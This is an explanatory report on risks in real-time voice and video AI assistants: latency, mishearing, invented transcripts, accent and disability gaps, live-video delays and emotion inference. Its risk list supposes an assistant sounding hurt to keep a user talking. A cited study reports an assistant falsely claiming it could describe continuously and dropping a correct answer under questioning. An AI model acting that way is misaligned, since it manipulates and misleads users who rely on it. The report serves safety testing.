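# Safety and reliability risks of real-time voice and video AI assistants

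## How real-time voice and video assistants work, and what can go wrong

A real-time voice assistant is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation at about the pace of human conversation, replying in a synthetic voice within a second or so. Some also take in live video from a phone camera or a shared computer screen, so a user can point a phone at a fuse box and ask which switch has tripped. These assistants run on large AI models trained on text, sound and images. Unlike older assistants used for tasks such as setting kitchen timers, they will discuss almost anything. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), though that count includes people who only dictate text.

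Speech carries paralinguistic cues as well as words, such as tone, pace, sighs, and the speaker's apparent age. An assistant can detect these cues in the user's speech and produce them in its own. For instance, 9to5Google (2025) reported that Google's Gemini assistant might respond to a user discussing a stressful topic in "a calmer, more measured voice". Typed chat lacks these cues and gives the system more time to respond than spoken conversation does.

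### The gap between turns

People in conversation start replying to each other within roughly a quarter to a third of a second. GPT-4o, an early model that handled speech directly, started replying after 0.32 seconds on average and 0.232 at its fastest, which OpenAI described as similar to human response time in its safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). A much longer silence starts to sound like doubt or a dropped call, so developers work hard to make assistants start speaking quickly. Google's newest voice model, Gemini 4 Live, starts after 0.39 seconds, down from just over a second for the September 2026 version, according to TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026).

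That leaves the model little time to reason before it answers. AI models answer hard questions better when they first work through the problem step by step, but this takes seconds or even minutes. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), a short technical and safety summary, reports results on Big Bench Audio, a test built from 1,000 recordings. The model got 95.9% of answers right with thinking set to high and 70.5% with thinking set to minimal, which means it made about seven times as many errors at the minimal setting. Google gives no waiting times for the two settings, so it is unclear how much longer users would wait for the more accurate answers.

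The gap also limits checking. A typed system can finish its answer, have a second model check it, and only then show it to the user. A spoken system that waited for this would reply too late, so it starts talking before the answer is complete. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a check that runs two seconds behind the voice lets five words through, enough for the user to hear "Yes, you can take both" before the check can stop it. A system that generates audio faster than the audio plays can check a short stretch in advance, but it cannot generate far ahead if it also has to react to what the user does next.

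### One question through three designs

Suppose a woman asks a voice assistant, in a worried voice, "I took my blood pressure tablet at eight, and… I think I took it again at noon. Is that all right?" The assistant has to handle her words, her tone, and the pause in the middle, and its answer ought to be checked before she hears it.

The oldest of the current designs is the cascade, a chain of speech recognition, a text model and speech synthesis. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. The first model writes down her words, the second composes a reply to the transcript, and the third reads that reply aloud. The text model gets no trace of the worry and answers as if she had typed. Her wait is a sum:

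wait = time to decide she has finished + transcription + first words of the answer + first sound of the voice

OpenAI describes the results as slow and stilted, with information lost between the models. In *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), its announcement for outside developers, OpenAI adds that the developer usually has to coordinate the stages when someone interrupts or changes direction. OpenAI is selling a replacement for this design, and its account leaves out what a cascade does well. The system has a written record of how it interpreted her words, and a written answer that it can hold back until a check is done. For a question about a double dose, that check may be worth the delay.

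A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio without relying on a written transcript in between. In GPT-4o, a single neural network handled all inputs and outputs. The input now includes the worry in the woman's voice, and the model can reply in a gentler tone. Whether it uses what it receives well needs to be tested separately.

GPT-4o's voice mode in ChatGPT, called Advanced Voice Mode, was half-duplex, meaning that it could speak only after the user stopped. It treated silence as the end of a turn, so OpenAI concedes that a brief pause or some background noise could make it speak at the wrong moment. In the kitchen example, it might start after "at eight, and…" and reassure the user about one tablet before she has mentioned the second. Developers can make the system wait for a longer silence, but this delays every reply by the same amount. A threshold of 0.7 seconds would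 be twice the typical gap between turns in human conversation, even before the model began to answer.

Using one model for both speech and reasoning had another drawback. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing GPT‑Live*, pointed out that Advanced Voice Mode was still running on a model from the GPT-4o era when OpenAI replaced it in July 2026. By then, people who typed to ChatGPT had long been using better models.

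A full-duplex model can listen and speak at the same time. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* compares it to a telephone, and a half-duplex system to a walkie-talkie. GPT-Live, OpenAI's full-duplex family, processes incoming sound while it produces its own, and many times a second it selects an action: speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt, or call on a tool. During the woman's pause it can stay quiet or produce a backchannel, a short sign of attention such as "mhm" that does not claim the turn. If she breaks into the reply with "no, wait, it was half past twelve", the model receives the correction while it is still speaking.

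GPT-Live also delegates hard questions and actions to a slower, stronger model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going in the meantime. The assistant can tell the woman it is looking into her question, chat for a few seconds, and then work the result into its reply. This recovers much of the thinking time lost to the turn gap. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 with delegation answered 75.2% of questions correctly and Advanced Voice Mode 0.7%, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 84.2% and 45.3%. Most of that gain presumably comes from GPT-5.5, since OpenAI rates the voice models as less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking in its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026).

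Delegation can also fail, because the voice model has to recognise that a question needs help. If it mistakes the woman's question about the tablets for small talk, she gets an immediate answer from the weaker model. OpenAI says that delegated work reflects the safety training of whichever model does it, so everything that isn't delegated depends on the voice model's safety training.

Tone can also be lost at a second point, when the voice model relies on a separate text model. Outside developers pair GPT-Live-1 with a text model of their choice. In OpenAI's sample code, the application passes the context of the conversation to a coding agent and gets back two short sentences to speak. In a product built that way, the model that works out what the woman should do may never receive the worry in her voice, even though the model talking to her does.

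Users hear whatever the assistant says while it waits as part of the answer, so filler like "that should be fine, let me just check" is already advice. Similarly, when a request needs several steps, Gemini 4 Live acknowledges the user at once and keeps talking while the work runs. Its 0.39-second figure is therefore the time to first sound, and testers have to measure the time to a considered answer separately.

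*One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* recounts that both halves of the GPT-Live design had precedents. The research lab Kyutai released Moshi in 2024, calling it the "first real-time full-duplex spoken large language model". Nvidia built its PersonaPlex model on Moshi and released it in January 2026. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, had already paired a foreground "interaction model" with a background reasoner in a system called TML-Interaction-Small. OpenAI's contribution was to bring the combination to a mass audience.

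### What was on the market in December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, on 8 July 2026. Paying users got GPT-Live-1 by default, and free users got the mini version. Subscribers could set how much reasoning the background model did, while the mini version called only GPT-5.5 Instant, the quick variant. The same spoken question to "ChatGPT Voice" could therefore go through several different systems, which matters when reading test results.

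Later that month OpenAI brought GPT-Live to desktop computers, where people could assign tasks to ChatGPT by talking (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations*). Outside developers got access on 10 September, including for use on telephone lines. They can still build around explicit turns, so a product that uses a full-duplex model may behave like a half-duplex one. GPT-Live-1.1 seems to date from October, because OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists its system card between two updates from that month. Developers could use it from 19 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026, *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*).

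GPT-Live launched without live video or screen sharing. Users who wanted either had to use the older voice modes, and OpenAI said it hoped to add both soon. OpenAI did not mention video in its September announcement for developers, and it is unclear whether the company has since added it to ChatGPT's version.

Google offered video earlier. In 2025 it made camera and screen sharing free in Gemini Live, its spoken assistant, on Android phones and iPhones, according to *Gemini gets more personal, proactive and powerful*. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, released in March 2026, accepts continuous streams of audio, video and text and replies in speech. Gemini 3.8 Live followed on 15 September with an Extended Thinking version, which Fortin and Schaeff (2026) presented to developers in *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*. Li (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended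 Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* that Google was also putting that version into its mail and note-taking apps.

Gemini 4 Live came out on 2 December. It runs in the Gemini app, in Search and in Antigravity, Google's programming tool (McNeal, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*). *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) also lists smart glasses and "proactive video" among the model's features. With proactive video switched on, the model follows a camera or screen feed and speaks when the scene changes. This is a significant change because the assistant can now speak without being spoken to first. Developers have proactive video only as a preview so far.

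It is less clear whether Google's models are full-duplex in the sense that GPT-Live is. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, called Gemini 3.1 Flash Live full-duplex in its write-up of an April 2026 talk by Google's Thor Schaeff. Google DeepMind's model card for the model mentions continuous input and immediate replies but does not use the term. Testers should probably ignore the label and test what happens when two people talk at once.

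### What people gain

People use real-time assistants to get help while their hands are busy, practise a foreign language, tell their children bedtime stories, or chat on the way to work. Google's translation model covers more than 70 languages and starts speaking in under two seconds. Businesses put voice models on their phone lines to take bookings and answer customers.

People who cannot easily type, because of a tremor, an injured hand or trouble with spelling, stand to gain more than most from these assistants, as do people who cannot easily see. TestingCatalog reports that Aira, which connects blind and low-vision users with human visual interpreters, is piloting Gemini 4 Live's proactive video. The pilot is a prototype that works alongside the interpreters, so it is early evidence that the feature can be used this way, but does not yet prove that it helps. Blind and low-vision users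 also have the most to lose from a mistake, because they may not be able to see that the assistant has misread the label on a medicine bottle.

In 2024, OpenAI said that assistants might also benefit lonely people by keeping them company, but worried that this might reduce their need for other humans.

### How OpenAI first listed the risks

Before releasing GPT-4o's voice feature, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave. They spoke 45 languages between them and tested successive versions in four phases from early March to late June 2024. They talked to the model in real time through the phone app, as a customer would, only in the last phase.

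The first risk on the list was unauthorised voice generation. Someone could use a model that can produce any voice to impersonate a real person. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o also imitated the user's voice unprompted. OpenAI limited the model to preset voices and added a classifier that compares the model's speech with the chosen voice and stops the output if they differ.

The second risk was speaker identification, which could reveal a private person's identity from a recording. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify speakers, and correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%.

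OpenAI then separated two kinds of guess about a speaker. An "ungrounded inference" is one that sound alone cannot support, such as a person's intelligence or religion, and the model should refuse to make it. A "sensitive trait" is one a listener could plausibly hear, such as an accent, and the model should hedge its answer. Training raised the share of such requests handled correctly from 60% to 84% in the released model.

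OpenAI also listed the risks of worse service for people with some accents, copyrighted material (it told the model not to sing), spoken versions of content it already banned in text, and erotic or violent speech. It thought such speech might affect people more than the same words in text.

OpenAI had less evidence on some other problems. It had anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened the model's safety behaviour. Red teamers feared that false claims would persuade more people if the model spoke them in an emotive voice. OpenAI discussed emotional reliance as one of the effects on society. Some early testers had spoken to the model as if they shared a bond with it, and one said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said such cases seemed benign but that the subject needed longer study.

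The figures in the 2024 card deserve some caution. For many of its tests, OpenAI had a synthetic voice read out existing written prompts, then scored a transcript of the reply. It acknowledged that this could miss the effects of intonation, background noise and people talking over each other, all of which distinguish speech from text.

The emphasis had changed by the time the GPT-Live card came out two years later. Red teamers tested the GPT-Live models with the surrounding safeguards switched off and found that the models already behaved acceptably on voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI picked out other areas for more work, including sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance, the last of which had appeared near the end of the 2024 document.

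### The main risks today

A current assistant can go wrong in these ways, among others:

- It mishears, or misreads what the camera shows. A man asks for an alarm at six fifteen and gets one at six fifty.
- It makes a bad emotion inference, which is a guess about someone's emotional state from voice, face or words. A woman with a heavy cold sounds flat, and the assistant starts to console her.
- It mishandles a pause or an interruption. A caller stops to find the last four digits of a card number, and the assistant talks over them.
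- It says something false in a pleasant, confident voice, and the user goes along with it. Accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong or harmful is called overreliance. A cook asks how long chicken keeps in the fridge, hears the wrong number and serves the chicken.
- Its safety training gives way in speech. A teenager on a noisy street gets spoken instructions that the same model would have refused to type.
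- The user develops emotional reliance, an attachment that becomes compulsive or exclusive or reduces the person's autonomy. A widower talks to the assistant every evening and stops returning his daughter's calls.
- It engages in emotional manipulation, which means changing what someone does or believes by exploiting feelings instead of giving reasons. A user says good night, and the voice sounds hurt and asks her to stay a little longer.

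## Testing whether the assistant hears and sees correctly

A perception test compares what an assistant heard or saw with what someone said or showed it. A mistake at this stage carries through everything that follows. For example, an assistant that mishears "six fifteen" as "six fifty" will set the alarm for the wrong time. Words and scenes are easier to test than guesses about a speaker's mood because a tester can write down the right answer in advance.

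### Word error rate

The standard score for speech recognition is word error rate. A tester writes down exactly what the speaker said, lines it up with the system's transcript, and counts the differences:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system swapped for others, D the number it dropped, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. Suppose two systems transcribe a caller's ten-word request, "please order fifteen milligrams of prednisone for my mother today".

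| Transcript | S | D | I | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| order fifteen milligrams of prednisone for for my mum today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| please order fifty milligrams of prednisone for my mother today | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The first transcript is scruffy but gets the mother the right dose. The second scores three times better and more than triples the dose.

### When one word matters more than the average

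*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well word error rate tracks real danger. Two clinicians compared 298 things patients had said with transcripts from commercial systems, and rated whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate matched their ratings poorly, as did newer scores meant to compare meaning. For example, turning "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding" reverses the meaning but counts as only one wrong word.

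One remedy is to score the important words separately. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) computes the error rate only over a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. Because the list doesn't change, a team can compare results from year to year. A list of medical terms would still miss a dropped "not" or a wrong dose, so negations and numbers need to be scored separately too.

An overall error rate can also hide mistakes on names. In the English dictation test in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), only 183 of the 10,776 words were names. Deepgram, a commercial recogniser tested without its custom-vocabulary option, got names right 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, but this added only about 0.2 points to its overall error rate.

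If the assistant fills in forms or places orders, testers can also check whether the exact value ended up in the record. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) did this with 200 tasks in which voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI phoned a simulated caller for missing details. An agent passed a task only if it got the value right on all three of an ordinary line, a noisy line and a call with interruptions. The agents passed 60% of the tasks involving dates, 47% of those with phone numbers, 8% of those with email addresses and 2% (one attempt in 60) of those with medications. A text agent passed all 200 tasks, so the voice agents had trouble with hearing the value and repairing mistakes, not with understanding the job.

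The simulated caller was more helpful than many real ones, since it spelled accurately and corrected the agent whenever it read a value back wrongly. Even so, when agents checked a value they had misheard, they ended up with the right one only 24 to 37% of the time. Some stuck to the error and others made up a replacement. Ray and Barres then told the agents to ask for the spelling, read it back, correct it and confirm it. This raised the share of tasks passed by 14 to 31 percentage points and added 21 to 28 seconds to a call. The extra time seems worthwhile for getting a drug name right, though perhaps not for a restaurant booking.

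### Finding out what a speech-to-speech model heard

Unlike a cascade, a speech-to-speech model may not produce a transcript that testers can score. Testers who judge its hearing by what it says back can blame the wrong part of the system. *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?* (Brückner, 2026) describes this problem from tests of GPT-Live-1 at Parloa, which sells voice agents to businesses. A model could capture the booking reference AB7K42 and pass it on correctly, then say "AB7K4" to the caller. With simpler instructions, read-back accuracy fell by as much as 40 points in some tests.

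Brückner therefore scored the transcript that GPT-Live-1 provides, after checking that it matched the value passed to other software. On ordinary English and German speech over a phone-quality line, GPT-Live-1's word error rate was within about three points of those of dedicated recognisers. On codes that mix letters and numbers, it did about as well as they did in English but trailed by 9 to 21 points in German. Smaller tests in Spanish, French and Japanese showed gaps of 11 to 18 points on such codes, so a team that tests only in English would miss the problem.

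### Accents and speech disorders

Average scores also hide differences between speakers. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognition models on about 43,000 recordings. All nine had error rates of only 1.5 to 3.5% on a standard set of clean, read English. But when Americans of several ethnic groups read the same sentences into their phones, every model had its highest error rate for Black speakers, and the gap with white speakers was statistically clear on eight of the nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

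Many of the newest recognisers contain a large language model trained on text, and researchers had worried that this would bias transcripts of unusual speech towards standard English. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that it widened the racial gaps. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B also had the most even error rates across six accent groups, ranging from 4.4 to 8.0%. Moderate background noise, however, raised its error rate for Indian-accented speakers from 7.8 to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadians barely changed. Testing accents only in a quiet room, and noise with only one accent, would have missed this combined effect.

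Those figures cover only transcription. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on whole customer-service calls. When American voices were replaced with a range of accents on online-shopping tasks, the share of tasks completed fell from 48% to 30% for xAI's agent and from 71% to 60% for OpenAI's, while Google's hardly changed. The voices were synthetic, so Ray and colleagues call the accent results "indicative rather than definitive". The agents date from late 2025 and early 2026, and each company has since released newer ones.

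The gaps are far larger for people with dysarthria, a group of disorders that weaken control of the speech muscles. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services. The best had error rates of about 1 to 2% on mild cases, but every service got more than 51% of words wrong on severe cases. GPT-4o sometimes switched to another language. Instructing it to transcribe word for word cut its error rate on severe cases from 60.1% to 52.9%. The study included only eight speakers, two of them with mild dysarthria, so it is stronger evidence that these services fail on severe dysarthria than that they work well on mild dysarthria.

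*Cripping AI* (2026) reports that speech systems often cut off or misunderstand people who stutter. AImpower.org, the nonprofit behind that work, wrote its rules for transcribing stuttered speech together with people who stutter, and asked speakers to judge the transcripts of their own recordings.

### Noise and other people's voices

Background speech disrupts voice assistants more than plain noise does. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice systems, including GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.8 Live, on simulated calls to an electricity company. The systems completed 38.7% of calls with no background sound and 41.4% with street noise, a difference too small to mean much. They completed 27.4% with café chatter and 8.6% with a television on. Some systems answered the television as if it were the caller, and others stopped talking whenever someone on the television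 spoke.

GPT-Live-1 and xAI's Grok Voice performed best with the television on, while nine of the systems completed fewer than 5% of those calls. The set-up partly explains the failures. Meyer and colleagues connected the systems themselves and left noise reduction off in at least two of them, so a well-tuned product might do better. But many developers will make the same choices, and customers do call their electricity company with the television on.

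### Words nobody said

A recogniser can also transcribe speech that never happened. The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on more than 13,000 clips from recordings made to study aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way. In one example from Koenecke (2024), a speaker describes a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript adds that he "killed a number of people". Whisper invented more text for speakers who paused longer, so people with aphasia were more exposed to the problem.

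Whisper writes text during silence because the part that produces the transcript is a language model, which generates likely sentences when the audio contains little information. Word error rate can't measure this failure because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero for silence. Testers have to count how often the system writes anything at all.

By that measure, the problem persisted in September 2026. Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) found that Whisper large-v3, still among the most widely used open recognisers, produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of an empty room and 97% of 600 music clips. Newer designs do better but still invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three of them (Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR) produced text for 25 to 29% of noise-only clips, and an experimental model trained to recognise uncertain sound did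 so for 4.5%. The two papers used different clips, so their percentages don't show exactly how much recognisers have improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) still lists hallucinations as a possible limitation of the company's transcription models but gives no rate.

Models that take in audio directly can make the same mistake. In one example from *HalluAudio* (2026), several models had to report what a speaker said in a clip with no intelligible speech. GPT-4o's audio version produced a sentence about rising tuition costs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced one about a film. A smaller model, Step-Audio-2-Mini, correctly answered that it heard white noise. One clip cannot show how often this happens, and the GPT and Gemini models tested are now old, so a team building on GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live should run its own test with silence.

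That test needs real speech too, because a model that never writes anything would otherwise get a perfect score. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had trained to write nothing when no one is speaking. It wrote words on 16.7% of the empty-room clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of the phrases people had spoken, compared with 69.8% for the standard model. Training on both silence and spoken examples of the phrases Whisper tends to invent worked better. Zolkepli's best model wrote words on 2.4% of the empty-room clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. However, it still wrote words on nearly half of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

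### One frame a second

A live video assistant receives a series of still pictures. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Send audio and video streams* takes one frame from the camera, shrinks it, sends it, and waits a second before taking the next. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, gives the same rate and warns that it makes the service unsuitable for fast-changing video.

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 50,000 metres in 3,600 seconds, or about 14 metres a second. It can therefore move 14 metres between one frame and the next. The assistant also needs time to reply, so the scene it describes is older than that by the time the user hears about it:

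age of the scene = time since the last frame + time to first sound + time to reach the important word

Suppose the last frame is a second old, the assistant takes 0.39 seconds to start speaking, as Google's newest voice model reportedly does, and the important word comes a second into the sentence. The user then hears a description of the scene as it was 2.4 seconds ago, and the car has moved 33 metres in that time. If the assistant says "the road is clear", it may have described the frame correctly, but the road may no longer be clear when the user hears it.

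The assistant can miss brief events entirely. A warning light that flashes once for 0.3 seconds has about a 70% chance of falling between two frames. Testers can measure the total delay by pointing the camera at a running stopwatch, asking the assistant to read it aloud, and comparing the number they hear with the one on the display at that moment.

### What blind and low-vision users found

Blind and low-vision people have tried live video assistants in more realistic conditions than most benchmarks provide. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use ChatGPT's voice mode with video, which OpenAI had released in December 2024. Six were blind and two had low vision, and they were aged from 18 to their early seventies. Each spent two hours on everyday tasks, such as telling spice bottles apart, finding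 an umbrella in a room and locating a lift. Two researchers stayed with them for safety.

The assistant did well when the object was still and its label was in view. It correctly picked out the chocolate bar with the most cocoa, and it told a man how to tilt a wrapper to reduce the glare. Participants liked that they could talk back and forth with it and didn't have to take photos. A woman with some remaining sight found a building's entrance by heading for the bright area, as the assistant told her to, and listening for people coming through the doors. Participants generally wanted to use the assistant alongside a cane, their hearing and their own sense of direction.

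The assistant did much worse when something moved. One man said he would rotate a bottle and asked the assistant to tell him when it could read the label. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. Several people asked whether it could describe things continuously, and it wrongly said it could. One woman had to ask "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times before she found it. A faster frame rate alone wouldn't have fixed this, because the assistant spoke only when someone spoke to it. Gemini 4 Live's proactive video is meant to remove that limit, so the bottle test would be worth repeating on it.

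The assistant also filled gaps with guesses. It told a participant who asked about the calories in some juice cartons that such drinks typically have 150 to 170 per serving, but her cartons had 35 or 100. It told another that a lift should be behind a wooden door, then admitted when she pressed it that it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It told people who had said they were blind to check a label themselves. In one case it read a scent correctly as ruby grapefruit, then switched to peppermint citrus when the user asked if it was sure. This is partly a problem of trust, but it also matters for perception tests, because a correct first answer does not prove that the assistant will keep that answer after a follow-up question.

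Chang and colleagues studied a small group and a product that is now two years old, so their results are best read as a list of failures to look for. Later work points to some of the same needs. In *Sighted by Default* (2025), three of seven blind or low-vision people who had used AI assistants said delays made the assistants unusable in changing situations. For *InSight* (2026), a blind man walked an unfamiliar route with existing tools and nearly fell over an e-scooter that his cane had missed. Be My AI, an app that describes scenes, required him to stop and hold up his phone. He wanted a tool that would describe his surroundings as he walked and leave his hands and ears free.

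### Choosing the test set

Teams can rarely tell from published scores whether an assistant will work for a particular group of users, so they need their own test set. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live reports overall results on three benchmarks but doesn't break them down by accent, disability or noise. For one of the three, Google turned written prompts into synthetic speech.

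Synthetic speech is cheap to produce, and it lets a tester change one thing at a time, such as the drug name or the level of noise. This makes it suitable for the hundreds of variations that a team reruns after every update. It is weaker evidence about accents and weaker still about speech disorders, where the result would reflect how well the synthesizer imitates the disorder. Real recordings should settle questions about both. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls for the affected communities to help run such tests, based on a case study of people with aphasia.

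The speakers should include the people most likely to depend on the product, with enough in each group to report its results separately. If possible, everyone should read some of the same sentences, so that differences in scores come from their voices rather than the words. They should also talk freely, because reading aloud removes many of the pauses and restarts that cause errors.

Test conditions should include quiet, street noise, a television, a second person talking, a whisper, and long stretches with no speech. Teams should be wary of speech collections already trimmed to the talking parts. Zolkepli found failures in 0.41% of clips from a trimmed set of podcasts and YouTube videos, and in 54.7% of clips from an untrimmed YouTube set. Noise also needs to fall on the words that matter. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) proposes marking the important word in a recording and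 degrading only that stretch, so testers can see whether the damage changes what the assistant does. Some items should call for no response, such as a remark to someone else in the room, which *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) also covers. For video, the test set needs moving objects, blurred labels, and questions about things that are not in the picture.

Testers should run each item several times. When Brückner repeated part of the GPT-Live-1 test, the overall score held steady, but about 20% of the items switched between right and wrong. A test also needs enough items to detect rare errors. If an assistant makes no mistakes on 300 independent medication requests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which is three divided by the number of trials, the usual statistical rule. Three hundred recordings from ten people provide less evidence, because an assistant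 that fails on one of a person's recordings is more likely to fail on the others.

The team should decide which errors block a release before it sees the results, and base the decision on what a user could lose. A misspelt restaurant can go on a list of things to fix. These errors are good candidates for a block:

- The assistant acts on a wrong drug, dose, sum of money or address, or on a sentence that has lost its "not", without getting the user to confirm it.
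- It carries out an action because of silence, music or a television.
- It reads out a label that the camera cannot see clearly.
- It tells a pedestrian that a road is clear.
- It fails one group of speakers far more often than the others on a task they need, even if the average is good.

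## Testing what it infers about the person from voice and face

Testers can check a transcript against a record of what the caller said, but it is harder to check a guess about what the caller felt. They have to rely on an actor's instructions, the caller's own account or the opinion of other listeners, and these can disagree. An assistant may pick up every cue correctly and still be wrong about the person, because the cues were not enough to show what the person felt. The same problem affects guesses about whether someone is drunk, how old they are and who they are.

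### From a voice to a mood

Traditional systems measure features such as pitch and loudness and pass them to a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled recordings to give each emotion a probability. A face classifier does the same with a picture of a face. A speech-to-speech model usually has no separate step for detecting emotion. Its encoder turns the sound into numbers, which a language model processes along with the rest of the conversation. The speaker's tone may or may not affect the reply.

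Information about tone can fade as a model processes speech. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, had a speech synthesizer read 353 tasks in a neutral voice and again in a mildly frustrated one, then tested two open models. A simple classifier using values from the models' encoders picked the frustrated clip from a pair 67% and 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy fell to 61% and 54% when it used values from the point where the models produced their answers.

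Some systems represent a mood as a point on two scales: valence, which is how pleasant the state is, and arousal, which is how worked up the person is. Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Sympatheia*, describe a research voice assistant that uses both, each running from −1 to 1. Sadness sits at −0.75 for valence and −0.65 for arousal, and tiredness at −0.15 and −0.75. When a classifier is unsure, the system averages the points, weighted by their probabilities. For a face that looks 60% sad and 40% tired:

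valence = 0.6 × (−0.75) + 0.4 × (−0.15) = −0.51

arousal = 0.6 × (−0.65) + 0.4 × (−0.75) = −0.69

That is an unhappy, low-energy state between the two, which seems reasonable. But a classifier that scored angry and relaxed as equally likely would produce a slightly unpleasant, almost neutral mood that matches neither. Dindar and colleagues call their coordinates a practical choice and do not claim they are universal.

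### The dispute over faces

Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals about emotion. One view grew out of work by Paul Ekman, who asked people in a remote community in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for instance, their child had died. Americans recognised these expressions with high accuracy, and the Papua New Guineans recognised expressions posed by Americans. According to the review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026), many researchers took this as evidence that people everywhere show anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness with the same facial expressions.

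Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed research on adults in many cultures, on children, and on people born blind. They accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But reading an emotion from a face also requires that people usually make that face when they feel the emotion (reliability) and seldom make it otherwise (specificity). They found weak evidence for reliability and almost none for specificity. An assistant depends heavily on specificity because it has to infer anger from a scowl, and people also scowl when they are concentrating.

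A later paper, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, cites a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected facial expression appeared in only about 22% of emotional episodes. An assistant that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most anger, even with a perfect camera.

Barrett and colleagues also think a common test method inflates agreement about which emotion a face shows. People who match a face to a word from a short list agree far more than people who describe the face freely. The method even produced apparent agreement about made-up expressions for invented emotions. This matters for AI testing because many benchmarks give models the same kind of short list.

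Defenders of emotion inference reply that both Ekman's followers and their critics studied too few emotions and too many stock poses. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos of events such as births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. The viewers reported what they felt, choosing from 34 emotions. When averaged over everyone who watched a video, facial movements were good predictors of the average reported feeling, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, and they distinguished at least 12 kinds of feeling.

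The averaging is important because predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. A single reaction captured 14.5% of the variation in the average expression in the United States and 3.1% in Japan. So the study supports using faces to learn how an audience responds to a film much more than using one face to learn how a caller feels. Viewers were also instructed to use their faces expressively, and the lead authors work at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-aware AI.

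*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), another study from the same company, found 28 dimensions of meaning that people in six countries read into faces. These dimensions describe observers' interpretations, which may differ from what the person feels.

Defenders can also point out that people rarely judge a face on its own. According to *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* (2025), people combine the face with the setting, which can override it. Barrett and colleagues would agree that context matters, so the two sides disagree less here than elsewhere. But if people rely mostly on context, the camera may add little. In *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable*, Goel, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2024) found that the situation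 alone often explained people's judgements as well as the situation and the face together. A team that wants to add a camera for reading moods should first check how well the assistant reads them from the conversation alone.

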